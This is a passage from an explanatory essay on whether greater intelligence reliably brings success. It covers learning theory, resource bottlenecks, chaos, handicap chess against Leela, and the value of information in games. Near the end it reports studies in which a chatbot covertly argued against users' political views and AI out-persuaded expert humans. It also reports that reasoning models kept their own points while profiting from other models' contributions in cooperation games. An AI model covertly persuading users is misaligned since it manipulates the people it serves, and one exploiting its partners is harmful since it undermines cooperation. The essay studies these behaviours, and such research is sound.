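Those models are now several generations old, but later research suggests the same thing. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that a wide neural network with random settings is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate an ideal general predictor by using the output of random programs as training data, and in 2026 a team extended the method by evolving the programs alongside the network. Researchers don't yet know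 whether networks favour all short programs or only some kinds.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a computer could choose the learning method. Suppose it tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. The probability is at least 99% that the chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back ones.

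This doesn't contradict Wolpert's example, because the guarantee covers only the gap between the two error rates. If all yes-or-no problems counted equally, the chosen model would be wrong about half the time both on the test and afterwards, so the gap would be small but the model would be useless. The error rate can be low only if at least one of the models suits the problem.

The experiments are good evidence that one kind of learner can succeed on many real problems because those problems share structure. They don't show that a generalist does as well on each problem as the best specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues treat that comparison as a separate part of their case, and that part doesn't need a no-free-lunch theorem.

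### How little simplicity helps a searcher

Giving simple problems more weight helps less with search than one might expect. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under weights like those in universal intelligence, some search methods do better than others once there are enough places to search. This is because some places are easier to describe. On a combination lock, 0000 has a shorter description than 7294, so under these weights it is more likely to be the right code and worth trying early.

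But they also proved that the average number of places any method must examine grows in proportion to the total number of places. With the lock, for example, a wrong code gives no clue about the right one, so if all 10,000 codes are equally likely, any method needs 5,000.5 attempts on average. Computer scientists call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Such problems are simple, because a short program can describe one by specifying the needle's location. They therefore keep a fixed share of the total weight however large the haystack grows, and that share is enough to make the average search time grow in proportion to the haystack's size.

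Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the share of places that a method must search may be tiny. In a related theorem about computable search methods, the constant that sets this minimum is around 2^−100 for a program 100 bits long. Even with a trillion places to search, the guaranteed minimum is far less than one attempt, so the theorem leaves room for large differences between practical methods. It does show that a simple problem can be very hard. A locksmith who opens a lock quickly uses information that wrong codes don't provide, such as the feel of the mechanism.

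### An ideal predictor with background knowledge

Simplicity is more useful for prediction. Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that researchers have tried to imitate with neural networks, averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues compare it with other predictors using a score called log loss. If a predictor gave probability *p* to what actually happened, its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits. The loss is 1 bit if *p* was 50% and 3 bits if *p* was 12.5%.

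Suppose a program has a weight of 1/1,024 in the average. The ideal predictor then gives any series of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program gives it. Because log₂ 1,024 is 10, the ideal predictor loses at most 10 bits more than the program over the whole series, however long it is.

The guarantee is weak against a program with a lot of built-in knowledge. If a rival's code includes an encyclopedia, its weight is so small that the ideal predictor could fall billions of bits behind. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the ideal predictor consult everything that its user already has access to, which could include the whole of the web. A program that uses an encyclopedia can then be short, because it only has to say where to look. For this version, they prove that:

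ideal predictor's loss − rival's loss ≤ the rival's extra information about the data + a constant

The extra information is how many bits shorter a description of the data would be if someone who already has everything the ideal predictor can consult also knew the rival's code. The constant doesn't depend on the rival or the data.

For example, the ideal predictor would lose about 100 bits on 100 tosses of a fair coin. A rival that predicted every toss correctly would lose none, but according to the theorem, its code must already have contained about 100 bits of information about those tosses, perhaps as a list of the results. A further theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such information, even if it uses random numbers.

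This is a strong reply to the claim that specialists must always win. One general predictor can nearly match every specialist on every series, except to the extent that the specialist has information it lacks. But no computer can run this predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, another that confidently predicts the opposite will get ahead by an unlimited amount on some series. The theorem also covers only prediction, so it doesn't help with needle-in-a-haystack searches or with the bad starting beliefs that can stop AIXI from exploring.

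### What nobody has proved about inductive bias

The ideal predictor may also predict badly. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that they can't be sure it will be accurate, but they say no realistic alternative would be much better given unlimited computing. They justify its preference for short programs by arguing that a learner should aim to do nearly as well as any method it could plausibly have used, but needn't match a method that only a clairvoyant could have chosen. This is a reason to prefer short programs, but it doesn't prove that the preference will lead to accurate predictions.

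Defenders of the argument ask Goldblum and colleagues what "low complexity" means and why anyone should expect it. The odd rule about the buttons would be simpler than the straight line in a language that had a one-letter command for that rule. Simple explanations have often worked in the past, but expecting them to keep working is itself a prediction about unseen cases, so the theorem about a series of problems applies to it.

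Ebtekar and colleagues consider their approach the only known answer to that theorem, though they acknowledge that several philosophers dispute that Solomonoff induction is the standard for good reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think no universal answer is necessary. They point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses chosen by the user. One can prove that a method makes good use of whatever set it gets. Cross-validation is better than its opposite in this sense, even though neither is better over all possible problems.

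Their approach justifies the method and leaves the choice of hypotheses to people who know the problem. For example, a mechanic who knows how washing machines work has good reasons to consider some faults and ignore others. That is enough to defend ordinary machine learning, but it doesn't explain how one agent could find good hypotheses for every problem it meets, as a general problem solver would have to.

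### Whether generality means anything without a distribution

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system generally intelligent is meaningless unless one states a distribution over tasks. Majumdar's definition of AGI has nine requirements, including succeeding on most tasks, adapting to new ones and coping with small changes. Each requirement depends on which tasks are included, how success is scored, what resources the agent has and, above all, how much weight each task carries.

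The answer depends on how the tasks are weighted. If an agent scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, the agent passes when all the weight is on the first task and fails when all the weight is on the second. Majumdar also proves that an agent's average under the least favourable weights equals its score on its worst task. The three repairers' worst scores are 0.4 for Dev, 0.1 for Erin and 0 for Carla, who solved the most jobs.

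Majumdar also argues that a slight change in the weights can make a general agent stop being general. If the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of the time, replacing 6% of the tasks with one that the agent always fails would disqualify it. Majumdar calls the necessary change arbitrarily small, but the proof works only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change is enough only if the agent already fails almost as often as the definition allows.

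These results are a problem for Hassabis, whose definition includes no weights and sets no limit on time or memory, and for Goldfeder and colleagues, who leave open which tasks are useful. Legg and Hutter do state their weights, though they had to choose a language to do so.

But a claim about generality can cover a range of distributions instead of one exact distribution. Majumdar allows such claims if the range is stated, and they can be informative. For example, Dev averages at least 0.4 on the five repair jobs however the jobs are weighted. Similarly, one can know that Beth will average more than Alice without knowing exactly where they will need to go, provided that enough of their trips are off Alice's memorised routes.

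## The argument that intelligence is seldom what limits success

A general agent can still fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Under Hanson's production function, being smarter doesn't help Erin repair more lifts once her workshop has run out of parts. Some writers think most of life is like this, because people run short of authority, money, data, time or luck before they run short of intelligence. If they are right, intelligence could contribute to success and still bring only a small advantage on average.

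### Power without exceptional intelligence

Patel argued in May 2026 that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals makes it the same thing as power, and makes Joseph Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could instead mean skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people aren't exceptional at that, and physicists don't run the world. An American president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Patel suspects that games such as Go mislead people because they reward strategic reasoning and little else.

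Patel gives intelligence a larger role in the success of whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make an argument like Henrich's about accumulated culture in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more work, not because he was smarter.

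Patel's readers replied that intelligence can be a strong cause of success without being the only one. One reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a great deal, even though charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks matter too.

A simple model supports this reply. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence, and all four follow a bell curve. About one person in 30,000 would be four standard deviations above average in power, but such people would on average be only two standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches. The most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent, yet raising anyone's intelligence would add as much to their power as an equal rise in any other trait. So one can't tell how much intelligence contributes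 to power by looking only at who has the most power.

### Planes and pilots

Hanson's method, raising intelligence slightly with everything else fixed, would measure that contribution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls it the marginal return to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His comparison is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can run short in the same way:

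- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people already do.
- People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
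- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. Clever researchers could learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or build a particle accelerator to collect the missing data. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still overstates the limits, and doubts anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of them.

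Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, express the idea of a bottleneck as a formula. Output, *Y*, depends on physical input, *P*, such as machines and manual work, and on intelligence, *I*:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the importance of the physical input, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose τ is 0.5, *P* stays at 1 and ρ is −1, so the inputs are poor replacements for each other. With one unit of intelligence, output is 1. Ten units raise it to about 1.8 and a thousand units to almost 2, but no amount can raise it above 2. If ρ is 0.5 instead, a thousand units produce an output of about 266.

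The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ρ. Kording and Marinescu base their main value for ρ on research into how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how easily intelligence replaces machines and manual work. They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has brought limited gains. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year as the number of researchers has grown, and information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. In a Danish study, workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

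This evidence is consistent with a bottleneck other than intelligence, but it has other explanations. Research productivity could be falling because scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case the harder problems that remain might require more intelligence. Adding researchers of the usual ability also isn't the same as adding abler ones. The Danish study covers early chatbots, so it provides little evidence about the systems of late 2026.

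### Why foresight runs out

Barak and Edelman focus on how complexity limits what intelligence can achieve. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They accept that the AI chief executive might process information far better than the human, but expect it to have little advantage in setting long-term strategy, because the distant effects of a decision are too hard to predict.

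The reasoning comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every day. Then:

days of useful forecast = log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error today)

If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, an error of 0.01 degrees in today's readings grows to about 10 degrees in ten days, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 10 degrees, the forecaster can see only about ten days ahead. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only ten more days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another ten.

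Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that simulations of the atmosphere can't usefully predict the weather more than about ten days ahead. Beyond that, a guess based on past weather at the same place does better. They add that some errors can never be removed, because quantum physics makes the positions of atoms uncertain, and chaos can enlarge that uncertainty until it affects objects people can see. Even unlimited intelligence wouldn't remove these errors. Intelligence could still help predict averages. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next summer may know how much rain a typical summer brings. But in some chaotic systems, the averages also change unpredictably.

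Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are hard to predict, like the weather, because they involve many people who are themselves hard to predict. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort helps most. Barak and Edelman borrow this distinction, placing engineering, law and medicine in the middle range and leadership on the cloud-like side of it. As evidence they cite the test scores of Swedish leaders, which are above average but not exceptional.

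The mathematics is sound for chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies and countries may not meet the formal definition, so the limit applies there only by analogy. Nobody has shown how quickly errors grow in a business plan, or whether they grow at a steady rate.

### Steering and compounding

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if the prevalence of chaos and the need for prediction ruled out successful planning, people couldn't plan successfully either, yet they do. They succeed by finding the parts of the world that are regular. The important question is how much regularity they have missed, and chaos theory doesn't settle it.

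The same essay points out that an agent can often control a system that it can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically. But if someone vibrates it fast enough, it stays upright and its position becomes easy to predict.

Steering works because each correction removes the error before it grows large. If errors double daily but the agent can measure and correct them every morning, the error never exceeds twice the smallest error the agent can measure. Similarly, a driver couldn't say where her car would end up after a minute with her eyes shut, but she can stay in her lane for hours by making small adjustments.

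Pinball shows a less direct kind of control. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict only about four more collisions. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* treats this as a limit on skill, and notes that players often try to improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the game. A commenter replied that control usually means avoiding chaos in this way, since only a fool gets into situations where he must "perform like a genius" to do as well as someone who avoided them.

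These replies weaken the chaos argument but don't show that greater intelligence brings success. Nobody can yet push the atmosphere hard enough to steer it. Systems that are easy to steer may not take much intelligence to control. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting anything. Intelligence helps most where someone has to work out which small push will have a large effect.

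Another reply is that money and technology can compound. The weather varies within a fixed range, but economies have kept growing for centuries. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 12% a year while the other grows by 10%, the first will be about 1.7 times as large after 30 years, and neither needs to know what will happen in year 30. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of the future well enough, while elaborate plans are more sensitive to noise. That may be true of forecasts, but a firm can also grow faster by inventing things, and an invention keeps its value even if nobody predicted its uses.

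In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and shared the essay's doubts about an AI defeating humanity through an impossibly intricate plan. But he thought the data on chief executives provided almost no evidence on whether mental ability helps with long-term planning, because executives also have decades of experience and many abilities that cognitive tests barely measure.

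### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a direct test of intelligence against resources, because a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, described playing the chess program Stockfish with various handicaps. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

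expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

The expected score is the weaker player's, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, so with equal pieces titotal could expect about one point in 1.3 million games.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. The method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the standard piece values, titotal began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would increase the advantage to 50%, with 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces with which to set traps.

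titotal won about half the games when Stockfish was missing two bishops. A missing rook helped much less, and titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to get a win. A rook normally stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish could play the opening on nearly equal terms and had often won back most of the difference before titotal's extra rook came into play.

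titotal concluded that there is always some shortage of resources that intelligence can't overcome. That must be true in chess, since no player could win with a king alone. But the experiment was a poor guide to how large the shortage has to be, because Stockfish wasn't designed for these games. It chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. Without a queen, it then expects to lose whatever it does, so it has little reason to choose the moves that a person would find hardest to answer.

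LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the program Leela Chess Zero, is designed for such games. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project began with a setting called contempt, which makes a program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Developers then trained neural networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger. LeelaQueenOdds was trained against a model of strong but fallible human players, so it steers towards positions where people make mistakes.

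Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as good as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even with LeelaQueenOdds in blitz, which gives each player only a few minutes. A typical international master is rated about 2400, 1,300 points above titotal. In bullet chess, which is faster still, the best score anyone had with the white pieces over at least ten games was almost 35%, according to grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, drew a bullet match against LeelaQueenOdds. But he lost blitz matches to the related programs by 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook, as Kaufman recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

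The most recent results use a slightly smaller handicap, in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to win more than they lost over 30 games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best player lost 32 to 25.

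Time makes a great difference to these results. With a rook missing, Leela won 39 blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, 17 players with an average rating of 2166 played Leela at the same handicap in slow games, with 90 minutes each. Leela won 18 of those games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a rating of 2321. Having 90 minutes to think instead of a few therefore lowered Leela's rating by about 600 points. Even in the slow games, everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with more than 90%.

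People also need skill to use an advantage. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often could not beat their father, who played in local tournaments, even with an extra queen. This fits Kording and Marinescu's view that intelligence and resources are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has enough of the other.

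The chess results can't be converted into a figure for other conflicts. titotal notes that secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side in real life, but that the difference in resources can also be far greater than a queen.

### A forecast about persuasion

Outside games, critics have made testable claims about particular skills. Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much with persuasion, giving the example of talking a child out of a toy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted more exactly that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

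The evidence on persuasion has gone largely against the sceptics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Trained people had evidently not reached the limit of persuasion. But giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the sceptics' exact prediction could still be right. The comparison also doesn't separate reasoning from the AI's other advantages, such as how much it knows.

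Circumstances matter at least as much as intelligence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21. Something other than the chatbot's ability to argue limited the covert effect, perhaps how seldom the topic came up or how little attention people paid.

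Neither experiment tests the prediction about elections. A fair test would give AI systems and teams of trained forecasters the same information and ask them to predict events in both the near and the distant future. If Barak and Edelman are right, any lead the AI systems have should shrink as the events become more distant. A lead that stayed just as large for events several years away would be strong evidence against their view.

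### Signs that intelligence is the limit

Researchers can vary intelligence alone in chess but rarely in science or politics, so Amodei suggests indirect signs that a lack of intelligence is limiting success. He applies them to the tools and techniques behind much of the progress in biology, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscope.

Amodei estimates that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He points out that the same few people keep making them, which suggests skill and not a long search that anyone could have carried out. Scientists could also have made some discoveries much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei adds that many successful projects were small and poorly funded, so money can't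 have been the main obstacle.

Each sign could mislead. People who make one discovery often get better laboratories and students, which help them make the next. Amodei also mentions promising work that was delayed for years because other scientists didn't support it. In those cases somebody already had the idea but lacked other people's trust, as Patel would expect.

There are also signs that more intelligence would not help. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task where little improvement on human performance is possible. Some, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already play almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly. On both kinds, the most capable agents should do no better than moderately capable ones, and on the hard tasks, no better than a simple rule.

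One able agent's failure is weak evidence that resources are the limit, unless agents suited to the task have failed too. In handicap chess, for example, anyone who had seen only Stockfish play without its queen would have thought that no program could beat a good player that way. LeelaQueenOdds won with the same handicap because its developers had trained it for that situation.

The limit can also change during a single project. A cleverer chemist may find a promising cancer drug in a month instead of a year, but doctors who want to know whether patients live five years longer still have to wait five years.

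## When other agents make greater intelligence a disadvantage

Linch gives the example of an agent that others trust because it is less able. Greater intelligence would leave that agent worse off, whereas another pilot would merely be of no use to an air force that has run out of planes. Greater intelligence can't easily harm an agent in this way if its surroundings don't react to what it knows.

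### Why a lone agent gains from knowing more

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who decides alone. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose a farmer must plant either wheat or rice before a season that is equally likely to be dry or wet. Wheat gives her a utility of 80 in a dry season and 20 in a wet one, while rice gives her 30 and 90. Without a forecast she should plant rice, which averages 60 against 50 for wheat. Now suppose she can hear a free forecast that is right four times in five.

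| | Wheat | Rice | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a "dry" forecast | 68 | 42 | 68 |
| After a "wet" forecast | 32 | 78 | 78 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 73 |

The table contains the whole proof. A farmer who ignores the forecast gets the average of one column. A farmer who listens gets the average of the larger number in each row, which can't be lower than the average of either column. In general, if *e* is an observation, *a* is an action and EU(*a* | *e*) is the action's expected utility after that observation:

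Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

On the left side, the agent picks the best action for each observation, and on the right, it picks one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow write in *Don't Look Now* that "the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums". The two sides are equal if no forecast would change the farmer's choice.

David Blackwell compared sources of information in the early 1950s. He used the term garbling for adding random noise to a source. The forecast in the table, for example, is a perfect forecast with a fifth of its reports reversed at random. Without the noise, it would be worth 85 to the farmer. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes Blackwell's result that garbling can't help a lone decision-maker. He also proved the converse, that one source is at least as good as another for every decision only if the second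 is a garbled version of the first. This is the same idea as dominance, applied to sources of information instead of agents.

Both theorems are about information, which intelligence often supplies. A farmer who can work out the coming weather from signs that her neighbours see but can't interpret has in effect made her own forecast. The comparison is imperfect because thinking takes time, and Good's theorem covers only information that takes no time or other resources to get.

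According to Ahmed and Salow, the theorem also assumes that looking does not affect any event on which success depends, and that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability. They argue that the theorem can fail even for a lone agent. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. A viewer can only narrow the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even.

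Before looking, she thinks each bet has an even chance and buys neither. If she looks and the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the "even" bet and loses. She would buy the losing bet at every other position too, so she does better not to look. She can't protect herself by betting on the middle position, because she doesn't know which three positions she has narrowed it to. The argument depends on a disputed account of what people learn from an imprecise look, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge. If they are right, a little more knowledge can leave even a lone agent worse off, in what Ngo calls the "valley of bad thinking".

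### Two farmers and a forecast

The assumption that looking doesn't affect what happens is much harder to defend when other people respond to what an agent knows. Suppose two farmers, Farah and Gus, know that exactly one of their crops will fail, and that each crop is equally likely to fail. The good crop will be worth 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they receive, so receiving 100 gives a utility of 10 and receiving 50 gives about 7.07. They can agree before the harvest to share whatever grows.

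| | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| They don't share | 5 | 5 |
| They share, and neither can foresee the failure | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Farah can secretly foresee the failure | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Gus knows that Farah can foresee it | 5 | 5 |

Without an agreement, each farmer has an even chance of 10 or nothing, which averages 5. Sharing guarantees each of them 7.07. If Farah can secretly foresee which crop will fail, she shares only when it is hers. She then gets 7.07 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 8.54. Gus does worse, because he shares his good crops and gets nothing when his crop fails.

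Once Gus knows what Farah can do, he can infer from an offer to share that his own crop will be good, so he refuses. Farah now gets 5, less than the 7.07 she would get without foresight. Her foresight is just as accurate as before, so the harm comes entirely from Gus knowing about it. A lone agent can always ignore information it doesn't want. Farah could promise to ignore hers, but Gus has no reason to believe her, since she would gain by breaking the promise.

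If Gus accepts Farah's offers, he gains 2.07 on average when she can't foresee the failure and loses 1.46 when she can. He should accept as long as he thinks the probability that she can foresee it is below about 0.59. Farah's ability therefore harms her only if Gus thinks she probably has it.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other, because nobody will insure a house that everyone knows is about to burn down. If a newspaper announced which crop would fail, Farah and Gus would both get 5, even though neither would be cleverer than the other.

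Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain an advantage from having no alternative. Suppose Alice and Beth drive toward a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If one drives on while the other waits, the one who drives on gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, they get 2 each, and if both drive on, they get nothing. When neither can see the other and both follow the same policy, the only stable policy is to drive on half the time, which gives each an average of 1.5. If Beth can see Alice's car and Alice knows it, Alice drives on and Beth waits, getting only 1. Alice would win in the same way if Beth could see that Alice's brakes had failed. But if Beth could see Alice without Alice knowing, Beth would average 2, so, as with the farmers, the extra ability is a disadvantage only when the other side knows about it.

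### When the harm can occur

Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues generalise the bridge example to games where moving first is an advantage. In these games, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) explains that Blackwell's ranking doesn't carry over to games in general, because extra information can shift the equilibrium in a player's favour or against them.

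Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. In these games, a player can guarantee at least as much with extra information as without it, whatever the opponent knows. This is why a reputation for strength doesn't hurt a chess player once the game has started, though it may discourage people from playing. At the opposite extreme, *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information, roughly those with one outcome that is best for all the players. Greater intelligence can be a disadvantage between these extremes, where people have something to gain from each other but also some reason to be wary.

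Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual examples compare two different games, one where everybody knows that a player is informed and one where everybody knows that the player isn't. Neyman combines both possibilities in a single larger game, so that one player's information can improve while what the others know stays the same. The better-informed player then can't be worse off at equilibrium. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, similarly finds that relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can remove the harm. Farah can still be worse off if Gus has found out about her foresight, but these results show that the harm comes from his knowing about it rather than from the foresight itself.

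Knowing more than a rival can also be a disadvantage. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study games in which the better-informed player earns less than the rival in the only equilibrium. That player knows more about the situation but can be less sure of what the rival will do.

### Experiments with people

Cooperation is a good test because clever players might either exploit their partners or see the value of keeping them. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, with 792 participants across several versions of the experiment. In the main version, students took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play in groups of people with similar scores. They weren't told how the groups had been chosen.

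The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. A player who defected against a cooperator therefore gained 2 points in that round, but if the partner retaliated from then on, the player lost 23 points in each later round, of which there were three on average.

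Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to players in the low-scoring groups who defected just after both partners had cooperated, giving up later rewards for an immediate gain of 2 points. In a different game, where defecting brought no immediate gain, both kinds of group did equally well.

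When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one unusual session, so the high scorers weren't simply kinder. In groups with mixed scores, the high scorers cooperated more and earned more, but earnings converged by the end, which is evidence against exploitation. Other people's intelligence was an advantage in this game, since a player with any given score earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring group.

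These players didn't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed players' scores to each other, and the players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted partners with lower scores less, which is almost the reverse of what happened to Gus. Known differences in intelligence can therefore reduce cooperation even if nobody fears the more intelligent person.

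### Experiments with AI systems

Two studies in 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, often gave less to shared funds than simpler language models did. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a fund that doubled whatever four players put in and divided the total equally among them. If each player has 100 points and all contribute everything, each ends up with 200. A player who keeps the 100 while the others contribute ends up with 250, but if all four keep their points, each has 100.

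OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games, and its reasoning model o1 in only 20. Making GPT-4o reason in 15 steps reduced its rate from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that reasoning was the cause than the comparison with o1, because the model was the same. But the effect varied greatly between developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93 of 100 games with extended reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 without extended reasoning.

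Li and Shirado then ran ten-round games. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in GPT-4o's contributions, but the more copies of o1 a group had, the less the group earned.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game in which each copy received 20 tokens per round. In every round, the agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. When o3-mini, another reasoning model, reasoned harder, its contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6. But its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 per round, less than the 40 it would have earned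 if nobody had contributed. Punishments also became more common relative to rewards, and each punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models almost always defected in games played only once, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the newer models were following instructions when they defected.

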